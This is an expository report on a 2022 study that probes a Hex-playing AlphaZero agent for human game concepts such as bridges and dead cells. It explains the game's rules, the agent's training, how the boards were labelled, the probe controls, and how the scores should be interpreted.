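# Whether a Hex-playing AlphaZero agent uses the concepts that can be decoded from its network

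## The Hex agent, the 2022 study and what it found

Hex is a board game in which two players each try to build an unbroken chain of stones across a board of hexagonal cells. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018, is a method for training a neural network to play such games. The network starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Researchers and commentators often describe AlphaZero's moves in human terms, as if the program recognised the same patterns they do. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined whether that description holds for one Hex-playing agent. They searched the network's internal activity for nine patterns familiar to human players, and separately tested whether the agent's moves respected those patterns.

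A researcher may be able to predict from a network's activity that a pattern is on the board, even though the network does not use that information to choose a move. Hex is a convenient game for studying this because its rules are short and its patterns have exact definitions.

### The rules of Hex

The Hex board is a rhombus. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the players take turns placing a stone of their colour on any empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board. The first player to link their two sides with a chain of adjacent stones wins. Piet Hein, a Danish mathematician and poet, invented the game in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash later rediscovered it. People usually play on an 11×11 board, but the agent in the 2022 study plays on a 9×9 board.

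Hex cannot end in a draw because of the shape of its cells. Suppose the board is filled with stones in any arrangement and each edge has a strip in its owner's colour. A path can start at a corner, where a black strip meets a white one, and follow the lines between cells, always with black on one side and white on the other. Exactly three cells or strips meet at every junction, so with two colours the path always has exactly one way to continue. It cannot fork, stop inside the board or come back on itself, so it must leave the board at another corner. The stones along one side of the path then form a chain between that colour's two edges, so somebody has won. Both players cannot have won, because a black chain from top to bottom blocks every white chain from left to right.

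With perfect play, the first player wins. Hex is finite and has no draws, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy. If the strategy ever called for the cell holding the extra stone, the first player could place another stone on any empty cell. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. This proves that the first player has a winning strategy but doesn't show what it is. Human players usually cancel the advantage with the pie rule, which lets the second player swap sides after seeing the opening move. The agent in the study learned Hex without this rule.

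### A bridge, move by move

A bridge consists of two stones of one colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. On a 9×9 board with columns a to i and rows 1 to 9, the six neighbours of d4 are c4, e4, d3, d5, e3 and c5. Black stones on d4 and e5 are not adjacent, but both touch e4 and d5. If those two cells are empty, the stones form a bridge.

A bridge decides the game in the following position, which was invented for this report. Black is trying to connect row 1 to row 9 and has stones on d1 to d4 and e5 to e9. White is trying to connect column a to column i and has stones on a5 to c5 and f4 to i4, plus a stray one on h8. It is White's turn.

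White plays e4, one of the two shared cells, and now needs only d5 to complete a chain from column a to column i. Black answers at d5. That stone touches both d4 and e5, so it completes Black's chain from row 1 to row 9 and wins the game. If White had played d5 first, Black would have won by answering at e4. If White plays anywhere else, Black can take either shared cell and win at once. But if White plays e4 and Black doesn't reply at d5, White takes d5 and wins.

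The two stones are therefore as good as connected, provided that Black answers an intrusion in the right place. A link that its owner can complete even when the opponent moves first is called a virtual connection, and the bridge is the simplest one. The bridge is also a template, a fixed pattern of stones and empty cells with a known consequence for play. The study treats positions like the one above as forced tests, in which the agent wins if it plays the template's moves and loses otherwise.

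### How an AlphaZero agent learns and moves

An AlphaZero agent consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes the current board and returns a list of probabilities **p** over the legal moves, called the raw policy because it comes before any search, and a number v, called the value, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. The value usually runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

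Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then explores possible continuations. It starts from the current board and moves down a tree of positions. At each position, the standard version follows the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, p(a) is its raw-policy probability, n(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N is the sum of those counts over all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has so far neglected. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search passes the result back up through the moves that led there. After a set number of these rounds the search returns an improved policy **π**, and the agent draws its move from that.

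The improved policy is stronger than the raw one, and training exploits the difference. The agent plays many games against itself with search switched on and stores each position together with the search policy **π** and the eventual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the actual outcome. The second, a cross-entropy summed over all moves, pulls the raw policy towards the policy that the search found. The third, scaled by a small constant k, discourages large weights. A better network improves the next round of search, which then gives the network better targets. The formula does not reward a quick win more than a slow one.

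Because the agent chooses moves using both its network and a search, a correct move after search is weaker evidence about the network than a correct move from the raw policy alone. In the position above, the reply d5 wins immediately, so a search that looks one move ahead will find it as long as it tries that move, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to a bridge.

### The agent and its strength

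Lovering and colleagues used an agent that Andy Jones had trained for an unrelated purpose. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones investigated whether experiments on small models that need little compute could predict the performance of models that need much more, and chose Hex because changing the board size changes the game's difficulty. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Lovering and colleagues later used the snapshots to study the agent's development as well as its final state.

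DeepMind used large convolutional networks, whose wiring reflects which squares are next to each other. Jones found that on small boards, much smaller networks of plain, fully connected layers were enough. Two layers of 512 neurons, about 500,000 parameters in all, could reach perfect play on 9×9. These networks have no geometry built in. At the start of training, d4 and d5 are just two of 81 inputs, and the network has to learn from play that they are neighbours before it can recognise any pattern of adjacent cells.

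Jones also replaced the search's standard way of choosing moves with one that solves a small optimisation problem at each position, so that a good discovery shows up in the search policy after far fewer rounds. This allowed the tree to be as small as 64 nodes. The search worked best with a constant c of about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work. The lower value gives less weight to the raw policy and more to what the search finds. But an empty 9×9 board offers 81 moves, more than a 64-node tree can try, so early in the game the search still relies on the raw policy to narrow the choice.

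To measure strength, Jones played the agents against one another and the best of them against MoHex, a Hex program from the University of Alberta that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Moving first is a big advantage in Hex, so opponents played games in pairs, swapping colours for the second game. The best agents reliably won one game of each pair against MoHex, which put them on a par with perfect play. Training an agent nearly to that level on a 9×9 board took about three hours on a single graphics card.

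Lovering and colleagues chose the agent from Jones's set that performed best on the 9×9 board. It has eight layers of 512 neurons, or roughly two million weights between layers (8 × 512 × 512), and it searches 64 nodes per move. Playing black against MoHex, it won 92% of its games. A perfect opponent that moved first would never lose, so a win rate this high implies that black moved first. It also implies that the agent lost about one in twelve games that it could have won with perfect play. The agent is very strong but still makes mistakes, and its win-loss record doesn't show where it makes them.

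Jones's results also show how little such a record can reveal. Playing strength rose smoothly with computing power, and an agent with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones had not known beforehand whether performance would instead jump at some level of compute, which might have been a sign that the model had reached a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes Jones's result as one of the earliest cases of power-law scaling in reinforcement learning and reports similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago. If an agent learns the bridge at some point in training, a smooth curve of this kind will not show when.

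### Probes, behavioural tests and interventions

Lovering and colleagues therefore used two tools from research on language models, where researchers had already faced the same problem, that a model can score well on a task for the wrong reasons.

The first tool is the probe, a simple linear classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict whether, say, the board contains a bridge. Activations are the numbers a layer produces for a given board, and each layer of this agent produces 512 of them. If the probe predicts better than a suitable control does, the concept is decodable from that layer. For their control, Lovering and colleagues used the same boards with the cells scrambled in the same way each time, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of Hex.

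The second is the behavioural test, which uses a board built so that the agent's moves show whether it acts on a concept. The bridge position above could be used for this. The test measures only the agent's moves, not what happens inside the network.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the network's activations, for example by removing whatever indicates a bridge, and checks whether the agent's moves change as the concept predicts. If they do, the decoded information helped produce the moves.

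A probe cannot replace an intervention, because it doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a layer's activations have the form h = r + b·u, where b is 1 if there is a bridge and 0 if there is none, u is a fixed direction, and r holds everything else the layer represents and has no component along u. A probe that measures h along u recovers b perfectly. Suppose also that two networks are identical up to this layer, but the later layers respond to u in only one of them. In the other, the later layers' weights cancel u, so b affects neither the policy nor the value. The probe scores 100% on both networks, so telling them apart requires changing b and observing the output.

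Adding a behavioural test to a probe narrows the possibilities but does not establish that the agent uses the concept its network encodes. An agent that encodes bridges and plays them correctly might be getting its correct moves from the search, or from another feature of the network that happens to agree with the bridge on the test boards. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* contains probes and behavioural tests but no interventions, and it acknowledges that a network may encode information that it does not use.

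### The study and its result

Charles Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde, George Konidaris, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Littman, all at Brown University, presented the study in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at the end of 2022. Lovering and Forde were joint first authors. An earlier version, by the same group without Konidaris, had appeared that year at a workshop on reinforcement learning in games, under the title *Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?* The conference paper also reports in which layers and at what stage of training the concepts appear.

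Seven of the nine concepts are positive, meaning that they identify cells to play. They are the bridge, larger connecting patterns, edge patterns and patterns for fights along the edge. The other two are negative and identify cells to leave alone. A dead cell is an empty cell whose colour cannot affect who wins, however the rest of the board fills up. A captured cell already counts as one player's, because that player can answer any intrusion and make the intruding stone worthless.

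Lovering and colleagues found that the network encodes the positive concepts well above the level of the scrambled control and that the trained agent plays them to win games. Patterns that win at once are easiest to decode from the final layers, and patterns that win only later in the game from the middle layers. During training, correct play generally improved before probe accuracy did, which the researchers take as a sign that the search discovers a concept before the network learns it. The agent handles the negative concepts less well. It improves with training, but by the end it still wastes moves on the cells these concepts describe in about a quarter of the tests.

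In the study, the trained agent both encodes the bridge and the other connecting patterns and plays them. It does less well with dead and captured cells, but still leaves them alone in about three quarters of the tests. The concepts are sometimes summarised as "decodable but unused", which is therefore an overstatement. That summary may have come from the paper's warning that encoded information can go unused, which is a caution about what probes can prove, not a finding about this agent. In this study, the agent "uses" a concept if it makes the moves the concept calls for. Without an intervention, nobody can yet say whether the information that the probes decode produces those moves.

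## Defining the concepts and labelling the boards

To train a probe to detect bridges, Lovering and colleagues needed thousands of boards, each labelled according to whether it contained a bridge. A good probe score shows that these labels can be predicted from the network's activations, so how much it reveals about the concept depends on how closely the labels match it.

The researchers took their nine concepts from two guides for human players, Matthew Seymour's strategy guide and David King's online *Hall of Hexagons*. The online collection *Hex templates* contains the patterns from both guides and from HexWiki.

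### The nine concepts

Four of the concepts, the bridge, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span, are internal templates, which occur away from the edges. In *Hex*, Seymour groups the bridge with the templates of two and three stones and the other three with the templates of four stones. The three larger templates contain bridges and give their owner several ways to link the stones.

Larger patterns are worth learning separately because one intrusion can threaten several bridges at once. In an invented example, black stones on d4, f3 and e5 surround the empty cell e4. Each pair of stones forms a bridge, and all three bridges depend partly on e4. If White plays there, Black can answer at d5, which joins d4 to e5. The stone on f3 can then reach the others through e3 or f4, and White can block only one of those cells, so all three stones stay connected.

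The edge concept covers two templates, which are patterns that guarantee a connection from a single stone to an edge. In the simplest edge template, the stone is on the second row. For example, a black stone on d8 touches c9 and d9 on the bottom row. If both are empty and White takes one, Black connects by taking the other. This works like a bridge, with the edge in place of the second stone.

Two more concepts, the bottleneck and the escape, concern ladders. In a ladder, the attacker moves along an edge, threatening to reach it on every turn, and the defender blocks each threat. A bottleneck is a defensive pattern that leads to a ladder the defender wins. Suppose, in another invented position, that White has stones on a9, b9 and c9, and Black has a stone on c8 that is already connected to row 1. The rest of rows 8 and 9 is empty. Black plays d8 and threatens d9, so White must play d9. Black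 then plays e8, and White must play e9. If Black keeps going, White's sixth reply lands on i9 and completes a winning chain from column a to column i.

An escape is a stone in the ladder's path that lets the attacker break through. If Black already has a stone on g8 in the same position, Black's third move, f8, connects to it and threatens both f9 and g9. White can't block both, so Black reaches the edge and wins.

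The remaining concepts are the negative ones, dead and captured cells. Filling a dead cell wastes a move. Captured cells come in templates with at least two empty cells. If the opponent plays in one, the owner can answer in another, so the owner has no reason to play there first.

Whether a cell is dead depends on the whole board and is hard to compute in general, so the study uses small patterns in which a cell is known to be dead. The supplement to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* gives the "useless triangle" as one of the simplest.

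### Making the boards

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, using about 2,000 to train the probe and about 500 to test it. Their program made the positive boards by placing the template somewhere on an empty board and adding random enemy stones. It made the negative boards by keeping the same mix of stones but moving the template's own stones to random cells.

This design prevents a probe from relying on an estimate of how many stones are on the board. In real games, a probe could do fairly well that way because bridges become more common as the board fills up. In the generated sets, the number of stones doesn't predict the label.

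The researchers also varied which colour owned each template, whether the opponent had already intruded on it, whether it was connected to the edges, and whether its owner was to move. They generated boards for every combination of these four conditions, and only the connection to the edges significantly affected the results.

The intrusion condition complicates the definition of a bridge. If White has taken one of a black bridge's two shared cells and it is White's turn again, White can take the other and cut the link. The black stones still have the shape of a bridge, but they are no longer virtually connected. If such a board is labelled "bridge", the label describes how the stones are arranged, not whether Black can connect them.

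### Short-term and long-term boards

In the study, a concept is short-term if using it is enough to win the game and long-term if it is not. The basic procedure produces long-term boards, where the template is not connected to the edges. To make a short-term board, the researchers connected the template to its owner's edges.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* reports both short-term and long-term probing results for only the four internal templates, so only these allow a direct comparison between short-term and long-term encoding. Dead and captured cells appear only in the long-term results, which fits the definition, since filling a dead cell never wins a game. A fair comparison between dead cells and bridges should therefore use the long-term bridge boards. The edge and ladder concepts appear only in the short-term results.

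Connecting a template to the edges may also change what a probe detects. On most short-term bridge boards, the bridge's owner will win if they reply correctly. Moving the template's stones elsewhere will usually leave a gap, so the win is no longer guaranteed. The label "bridge" then nearly coincides with "the owner is winning", which the network's value output learned to estimate. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that estimate, even if the network did not represent bridges separately. Long-term boards have less of this problem because the template alone does not decide the game.

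### Accidental bridges and near misses

Two stones placed on random cells will sometimes form a bridge by accident, and how often depends on the geometry of the board. The figures in this part are calculations from that geometry, not results from the study.

A stone on d4 can form a bridge with a stone on e5, c6 or b5, or with one in the opposite direction from any of these. On a 9×9 board, 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of cells have the same relation as d4 and e5. Another 8 × 7 = 56 have the relation of d4 and c6, and 7 × 8 = 56 have that of d4 and b5. The total is 176. There are 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of cells altogether, so the chance that two scattered stones form a bridge is

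176 / 3,240 ≈ 5.4%.

If half of the boards are negatives and nobody removes the accidental bridges, about 2.7% of all labels are wrong, or about 68 boards out of 2,500. Placing two enemy stones at random lowers the chance of an accidental bridge from 5.4% to 5.2%, because one of them may occupy a shared cell.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* does not describe a step that rejects such boards, though the released code may contain one. Even without it, a probe that detected bridges perfectly would still score about 97% against the faulty labels. Accidents hardly matter for the four-stone templates, because the chance of forming a given template by accident is below 0.06%. Each template has at most 12 orientations and 81 positions, or 972 placements, out of 1,663,740 ways to choose four cells.

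The labels for dead cells can be wrong in a different way. Any cell that matches one of the study's patterns is dead, but a cell can also be dead without matching one. A board labelled negative could therefore contain a dead cell, although this should be rare when there are few stones.

A more serious weakness is that most negative boards are too easy. The stones of a bridge are always two steps apart, whereas two random stones are usually much further apart. Of the 3,240 pairs of cells, only 559, or about 17%, are within two steps of each other. A probe that detected only whether the two stones were that close would be right on every positive board and about 83% of the negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative boards, its accuracy would be about 91%, only six percentage points below that of the perfect bridge detector.

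A probe that detects only closeness between stones would also beat the scrambled control, because scrambling the cells destroys closeness along with the bridges. A stricter data set would include close pairs that are not bridges as negatives. Stones on d4 and d6, for example, are two steps apart but share only one neighbouring cell, d5, so White can separate them with one move there. A probe that distinguished such pairs from bridges would provide much better evidence that the network encodes the bridge itself.

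The small number of possible placements also limits what the test boards can show. There are only 176 possible bridge placements, or 352 if the two colours count separately, for about 1,250 positive boards. Most bridges in the test set will therefore be in places where the training set also had one. A high test score shows that the probe can detect bridges with different surrounding stones, but is little evidence that it could detect one in a part of the board where it had no training examples. Edge templates have even fewer placements because they can only be moved along an edge.

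### Labels from a chess engine

Researchers can also use an existing game program to label positions. Thomas McGrath and colleagues did this in a 2021 study of chess, which Lovering and colleagues cite as concurrent work. McGrath's team used similar probes on the original AlphaZero, a larger network than the Hex agent, and found that it learned to encode many familiar chess concepts.

Many of the chess labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine. Older versions of Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up hand-written terms for material, mobility, king safety and other features. A high probe score on one of these terms means that the probe can accurately predict Stockfish's value for that term from AlphaZero's activations.

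How much this reveals about a human concept depends on the term. Material is easy to define because anyone can count the pieces, but king safety is a matter of judgement, and Stockfish's formula is only one attempt to measure it. If AlphaZero represented king safety better than the formula does, its activations might match the formula less well, and the probe's score would fall. A low score could therefore mean that the network lacks the concept or that it has a better version of it.

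Hex templates leave less room for such disagreement. Players agree on a short definition of a bridge, and a program can check for one without judging how good the position is.

### Labels from human comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took labels from human comments on Go games. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service on which volunteers reviewed the games of lower-rated players. They concentrated on 9,524 games played on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments. For each comment, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms it contained. They then trained probes to predict those terms from a network's activations on the position being discussed.

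They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. A wall, for instance, was a line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour. They could then compare labels from rules with labels from comments, using the same two networks. One network had learned by imitating 228,000 recorded games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, by reinforcement learning similar to that of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go.

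Tomlin and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC on the rule-based labels was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 on the comment labels. The words "wall", "eye" and "cut" scored between 0.64 and 0.74, although the rule-based labels, with their much higher average, covered the same three ideas.

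The researchers attribute most of this gap to noise in the comments. Reviewers often mention things that did not happen in the game and leave out features that are obvious to both them and the player. Some terms also have ordinary meanings. "Up" can refer to a direction on the board, but it also appears in many sentences unrelated to Go strategy.

A high score on comment labels can also mislead. Tomlin and colleagues included 60 non-Go control words, and one of them, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than almost all the Go terms. They suggest that such words tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts. "Fuseki", the term for the opening, scored about 0.85, but a probe might predict it from how few stones are on the board. A high score therefore means that the network's activations help predict whether a reviewer will use a word, which may be only loosely connected to the concept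 the word names.

The rule-based labels also had gaps. The rule for eyes, which are empty areas surrounded by one player's stones, missed any eye with dead enemy stones inside it. The researchers did not try to write rules for vaguer ideas such as influence. Comments cover these ideas, which is their main advantage over rules. Comments were less necessary in the Hex study because all nine of its concepts correspond to definite patterns.

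### Exact labels and realistic boards

The Hex study got clear labels by using artificial boards. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that such boards may not occur when the agent plays itself. They argue that studies based on human games face the same problem, because human games also differ from the games AlphaZero plays.

The reply is fair, but the difference may be much greater for the artificial boards. Players chose the moves in human games for a reason, while a long-term Hex board may contain a bridge and a few stones scattered at random. The Go study offers some indirect evidence that human games are not too foreign to a self-trained network. The scores for individual words correlated at 0.97 between the imitation network and ELF OpenGo, although only the imitation network learned by copying recorded games. This comparison is rough because the networks also differed in design and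 in the information they received about the board.

Unusual boards make weak probe results harder to interpret than strong ones. If a probe finds a concept on boards that did not appear in training, the network's representation extends beyond familiar positions, provided that the probe has not used a shortcut. A weak result could mean either that the network lacks the concept or that it represents the concept well in real games but not on unusual boards. This uncertainty applies to the lower probe scores for dead and captured cells.

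In Hex, researchers could get exact labels for realistic positions by taking positions from the agent's own games and labelling them by computer. The computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta has already built programs that do much of this work during play. One of them, Wolve, computes virtual connections at each position in its search and uses local patterns to find inferior moves.

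By the middle of a real game, almost every position would have the label "bridge", because players make bridges deliberately. Even if ten black and ten white stones were placed at random, Black would have about 1.5 bridges on average. Labelling positions by whether one particular pair of cells forms a bridge would balance the positives and negatives better, but it would make the task too easy. Whether there is a black bridge between d4 and e5 depends on just four cells, and a linear probe could detect it from the raw board alone.

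A more informative label would be whether two distant stones, such as d4 and h6, are virtually connected. This can depend on many cells and on several routes between the stones, so a linear probe could not in general decode it from the raw board. A program such as Wolve could compute many of these labels for positions from the agent's own games.

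## Training the probes and reading their scores

Once the boards had labels, the researchers passed each one through the network and recorded the activations at every layer. They then trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer and compared its accuracy with that of a second probe trained on scrambled boards.

### One probe for each concept and layer

A linear probe has a weight for each of a layer's activations h, plus a constant b. It computes w·h + b, where w is the list of weights, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. With 512 activations per layer, training fits 513 values to the labels of the training boards. The probe's accuracy is the share of test boards it labels correctly. The probes in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* use activations from only one layer at a time, not the network's weights, move probabilities or value estimate.

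The researchers also trained probes on the board itself, which they count as layer 0. The board records where every stone is, so it contains all the information needed to find a bridge. But a linear probe can only multiply the contents of each cell by a fixed weight and add up the results. Finding a bridge that could be anywhere requires checking how the stones are placed relative to one another, which a weighted sum cannot do. If a probe does much better on a later layer, the network has done some of that checking.

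The main reason for keeping the probe simple is that a more powerful one could check for the concept by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

The researchers repeated the procedure with three random seeds and on snapshots of the agent from different stages of training (21 snapshots according to the main text, 20 according to the supplement). Their charts show nine layers, though the network has eight, so they must count one extra stage at the input. Nine concepts, nine layers, 20 snapshots and three seeds make 4,860 probes, and the scrambled boards double that number. The probes are so small that, according to the supplement, all the probing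 took less than two and a half hours.

With 500 test boards and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A one-point difference between two layers could therefore be due to chance, and means little unless it recurs across seeds.

### Scrambled boards as a control

If half of the boards contain a concept, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A probe can do better than that without detecting the concept at all. Bridges need room, for example, so their stones lie on the edge of the board less often than scattered stones do. Of the 176 possible bridges on a 9×9 board, 96, or 55%, have neither stone in the outermost ring of cells. Of all 3,240 pairs of cells, only 1,176, or 36%, avoid that ring. Suppose that a board contains two black stones and that every placement is equally likely. A probe that predicts a bridge whenever the outer ring has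 no black stones would be right about 59% of the time. (This calculation is not from the study.)

The control is meant to account for cues like this. It shuffles the cells of every board in the same way, so if d4 moves to h2 on one board, it moves there on all of them. The researchers passed the scrambled boards through the same network and trained new probes on the resulting activations, keeping the original labels. Selectivity is the original probe's accuracy on real boards minus the new probe's accuracy on scrambled boards.

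At layer 0, the two probes should do equally well. Write the contents of the cells as a list x, the probe's weights as a list w, and the shuffle as Π. Then

w · x = (Πw) · (Πx),

because shuffling both lists in the same way only changes the order in which the products are added. For every probe on the real boards, there is a probe on the scrambled boards that makes exactly the same predictions. In the example above, the 32 cells of the outer ring end up scattered over the board, but the control probe can learn their new positions and still reach 59%. Selectivity at layer 0 should therefore be zero, apart from chance variation in training.

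This no longer holds once the board enters the network. The first layer computes something of the form f(Wx + a), which becomes f(WΠx + a) on a scrambled board. The new probe can adapt to the shuffle, but the agent's training has already fixed the weights W. If the network has learned to combine neighbouring cells, it will now combine cells that were far apart on the real board, and the result will be of little use for finding bridges.

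An untrained version of this network should also have a selectivity of about zero. If the entries of W are random and independent, shuffling its columns gives a matrix with the same distribution, so neither kind of board has an advantage on average. This also holds for the later layers, because they depend on the board only through the first layer's output. Any consistent selectivity in the trained agent must therefore come from training. A convolutional network would be harder to interpret, because its architecture treats neighbouring cells differently from distant ones even before training.

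The researchers also found evidence, without training a probe, that the network represents adjacency. The first layer assigns each cell a list of numbers, its embedding, and the researchers compared cells by multiplying their embeddings together. According to the project page for *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, the cells with the most similar embeddings were nearly always neighbours on the board by the 15th of 20 snapshots. Bridges depend on adjacency, but so do many other board features, so the embeddings don't show that the network represents bridges.

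### What selectivity can hide

Selectivity combines two effects. Let A₀ be the accuracy at layer 0, which is the same for both kinds of board. At any later layer,

selectivity = (accuracy on real boards − A₀) + (A₀ − accuracy on scrambled boards).

The first bracket is what the network adds by processing a real board, and the second is what it loses by processing a scrambled one. A network trained only on sensible positions may discard details of scrambled ones. Selectivity would then be positive even if the network made the concept no easier to decode than it was from the raw board.

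How much this matters depends on A₀. Accuracy on scrambled boards should not fall much below 50%, so if A₀ is about 60%, the second bracket can contribute only about 10 points, and a selectivity of 30 points would consist mostly of genuine gains. If A₀ is 95%, the second bracket could contribute as much as 45 points. The probes on layer 0 provide the number needed to separate the two effects, but the study's chart of selectivity shows only the accuracies of the best layer and the control.

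### The random-label control

The study describes its control as following Hewitt and Liang's procedure, but the two differ. Hewitt and Liang leave the inputs unchanged and replace the labels. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. One task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

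A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have achieved its score largely by memorising words.

The random-label control measures how much a probe can learn on its own, while the scrambled-board control measures how much its score depends on the stones being in their usual arrangement. A probe could pass the scrambled-board control and still have memorised a great deal. Suppose a layer has a separate signal for each pair of nearby stones, whether or not they form a bridge. A probe could memorise which of these signals correspond to bridges, one by one. It would beat the control because the signals depend on which stones are close together, even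 though nothing in the network would group the bridges together.

A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would be to give each of the 176 bridge placements a random label, 0 or 1, and train a probe to predict it. A probe that did nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones would be memorizing individual placements. This control would be used alongside the scrambled boards.

### How the concepts scored

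*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* shows the scores in a bar chart without printed values, so they are best read as comparisons. The short-term concepts generally have high selectivity. The four internal templates score slightly lower on the long-term boards. Dead and captured cells score lower than the connecting patterns, though the probes still find information about them.

Unlike the other short-term concepts, the two ladder patterns, the bottleneck and the escape, have low selectivity because the control probe detects them too. The researchers suggest that these patterns are easy to detect because they lie along the edges and have few possible placements.

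The shuffle would not hide such a pattern. Suppose, for example, that a ladder pattern consists of five black stones, all within two rows of Black's edges, and that the negative boards scatter the same five stones at random. Rows 1, 2, 8 and 9 contain 36 of the 81 cells, so five scattered stones would all land there about 1.5% of the time. A probe that counts black stones in those rows would be right on more than 99% of a balanced set of boards. The shuffle moves the 36 cells elsewhere, but a control probe can count stones in their new positions just as well.

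Low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the network fails to encode ladders. An accurate control leaves little room for improvement. In another invented example, if the control scored 95% and the real probe 99%, selectivity would be only 4 points, yet the real probe would make 80% fewer errors than the control. With scores of 60% and 90%, selectivity would be 30 points, but the real probe would make only 75% fewer errors. Comparing selectivity between concepts is safest when their controls score about the same.

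The low scores for dead and captured cells also need careful interpretation, because a linear probe can miss information that the network has stored in a more complicated form. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with a network trained to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The reconstructed positions still showed this reliably, so the 32 numbers must have contained the information. A small neural network used as a probe detected it much better. The Hex layers have 512 numbers each and are under less pressure to compress, so the problem may be milder there.

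A high score is also a poor guide to how much a concept matters to an agent. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's chess evaluation network six times, each time removing all the training positions that showed one particular concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. Probes of the normal network detected almost equally well whether only one player had a pair of bishops and whether only one player had a pair of knights. But removing the bishop positions lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo points, compared with 10.0 for the knight positions.

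Across the six concepts, linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss of playing strength. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the researchers instead used the difference in accuracy between the normal network and the retrained one. Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and removing positions may also remove other useful lessons. Still, the comparison of bishops and knights is a good reason not to use probe scores to rank the Hex concepts by importance.

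### Where in the network the concepts are clearest

The researchers took a concept's location to be the layer with the most accurate probe for it. This was usually a middle layer for long-term concepts and a final layer for short-term ones. The project page for *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* compares this with language models, where the middle layers tend to be best for syntax and the upper layers to hold task-specific information. It adds that McGrath's team found a consistent pattern in chess.

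One possible explanation is that the final layers are closest to the network's outputs. On a short-term board, the concept determines which move wins now, so the outputs depend on it directly. A bridge in the middle of scattered stones is less closely connected to the next move. The middle layers may detect the bridge, and later layers may then combine it with other information, making it harder for a linear probe to separate.

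Short-term concepts may also take more steps to compute. The network has to recognise the template and then follow chains of adjacent stones to both edges, and each layer could build on the one before. But another of Jones's agents, with only two layers of 1,024 neurons and about as many weights between layers as the eight-layer agent, had the same win rate as black against MoHex. Strong play evidently does not require many layers, although an agent that has them may still use them.

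The short-term probes may instead mostly detect the value estimate, which the network prepares in its final layers. To test this, researchers could add negative boards on which the same player is winning in some other way. If the most accurate probe were then at an earlier layer, the value estimate would be the main explanation for the original pattern.

The supplement to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* repeats the layer analysis on the two-layer agent and two others, one with four layers of 512 neurons and one with eight layers of 256. The pattern recurs across these designs, so it does not depend on one particular network. The two-layer agent is weak evidence for this, though, because a network with only two layers hardly has a middle.

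Choosing the best layer by accuracy alone can favour a less selective one, as Hewitt and Liang showed in ELMo. The first layer predicted parts of speech slightly better than the second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, at 26.0 points against 31.4, because it also made individual words easier to memorise. In the Hex network, control accuracy may also vary between layers. If it falls with depth, choosing layers by selectivity would move the peaks towards the end of the network. The pattern would also be more convincing if the differences in accuracy between layers were large, but a chart that counts only the most accurate layer does not show their size.

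### What a board-level label leaves out

All these probes classify the whole board as yes or no, such as whether there is a bridge somewhere on it. A player also needs to know where the bridge is and where the opponent has intruded. For the bridge between d4 and e5, the right reply is d5 or e4, depending on where White intrudes. The label is "bridge" in both cases, and for a bridge anywhere else on the board. With 176 placements and two possible replies for each, this one label covers 352 situations that call for different responses.

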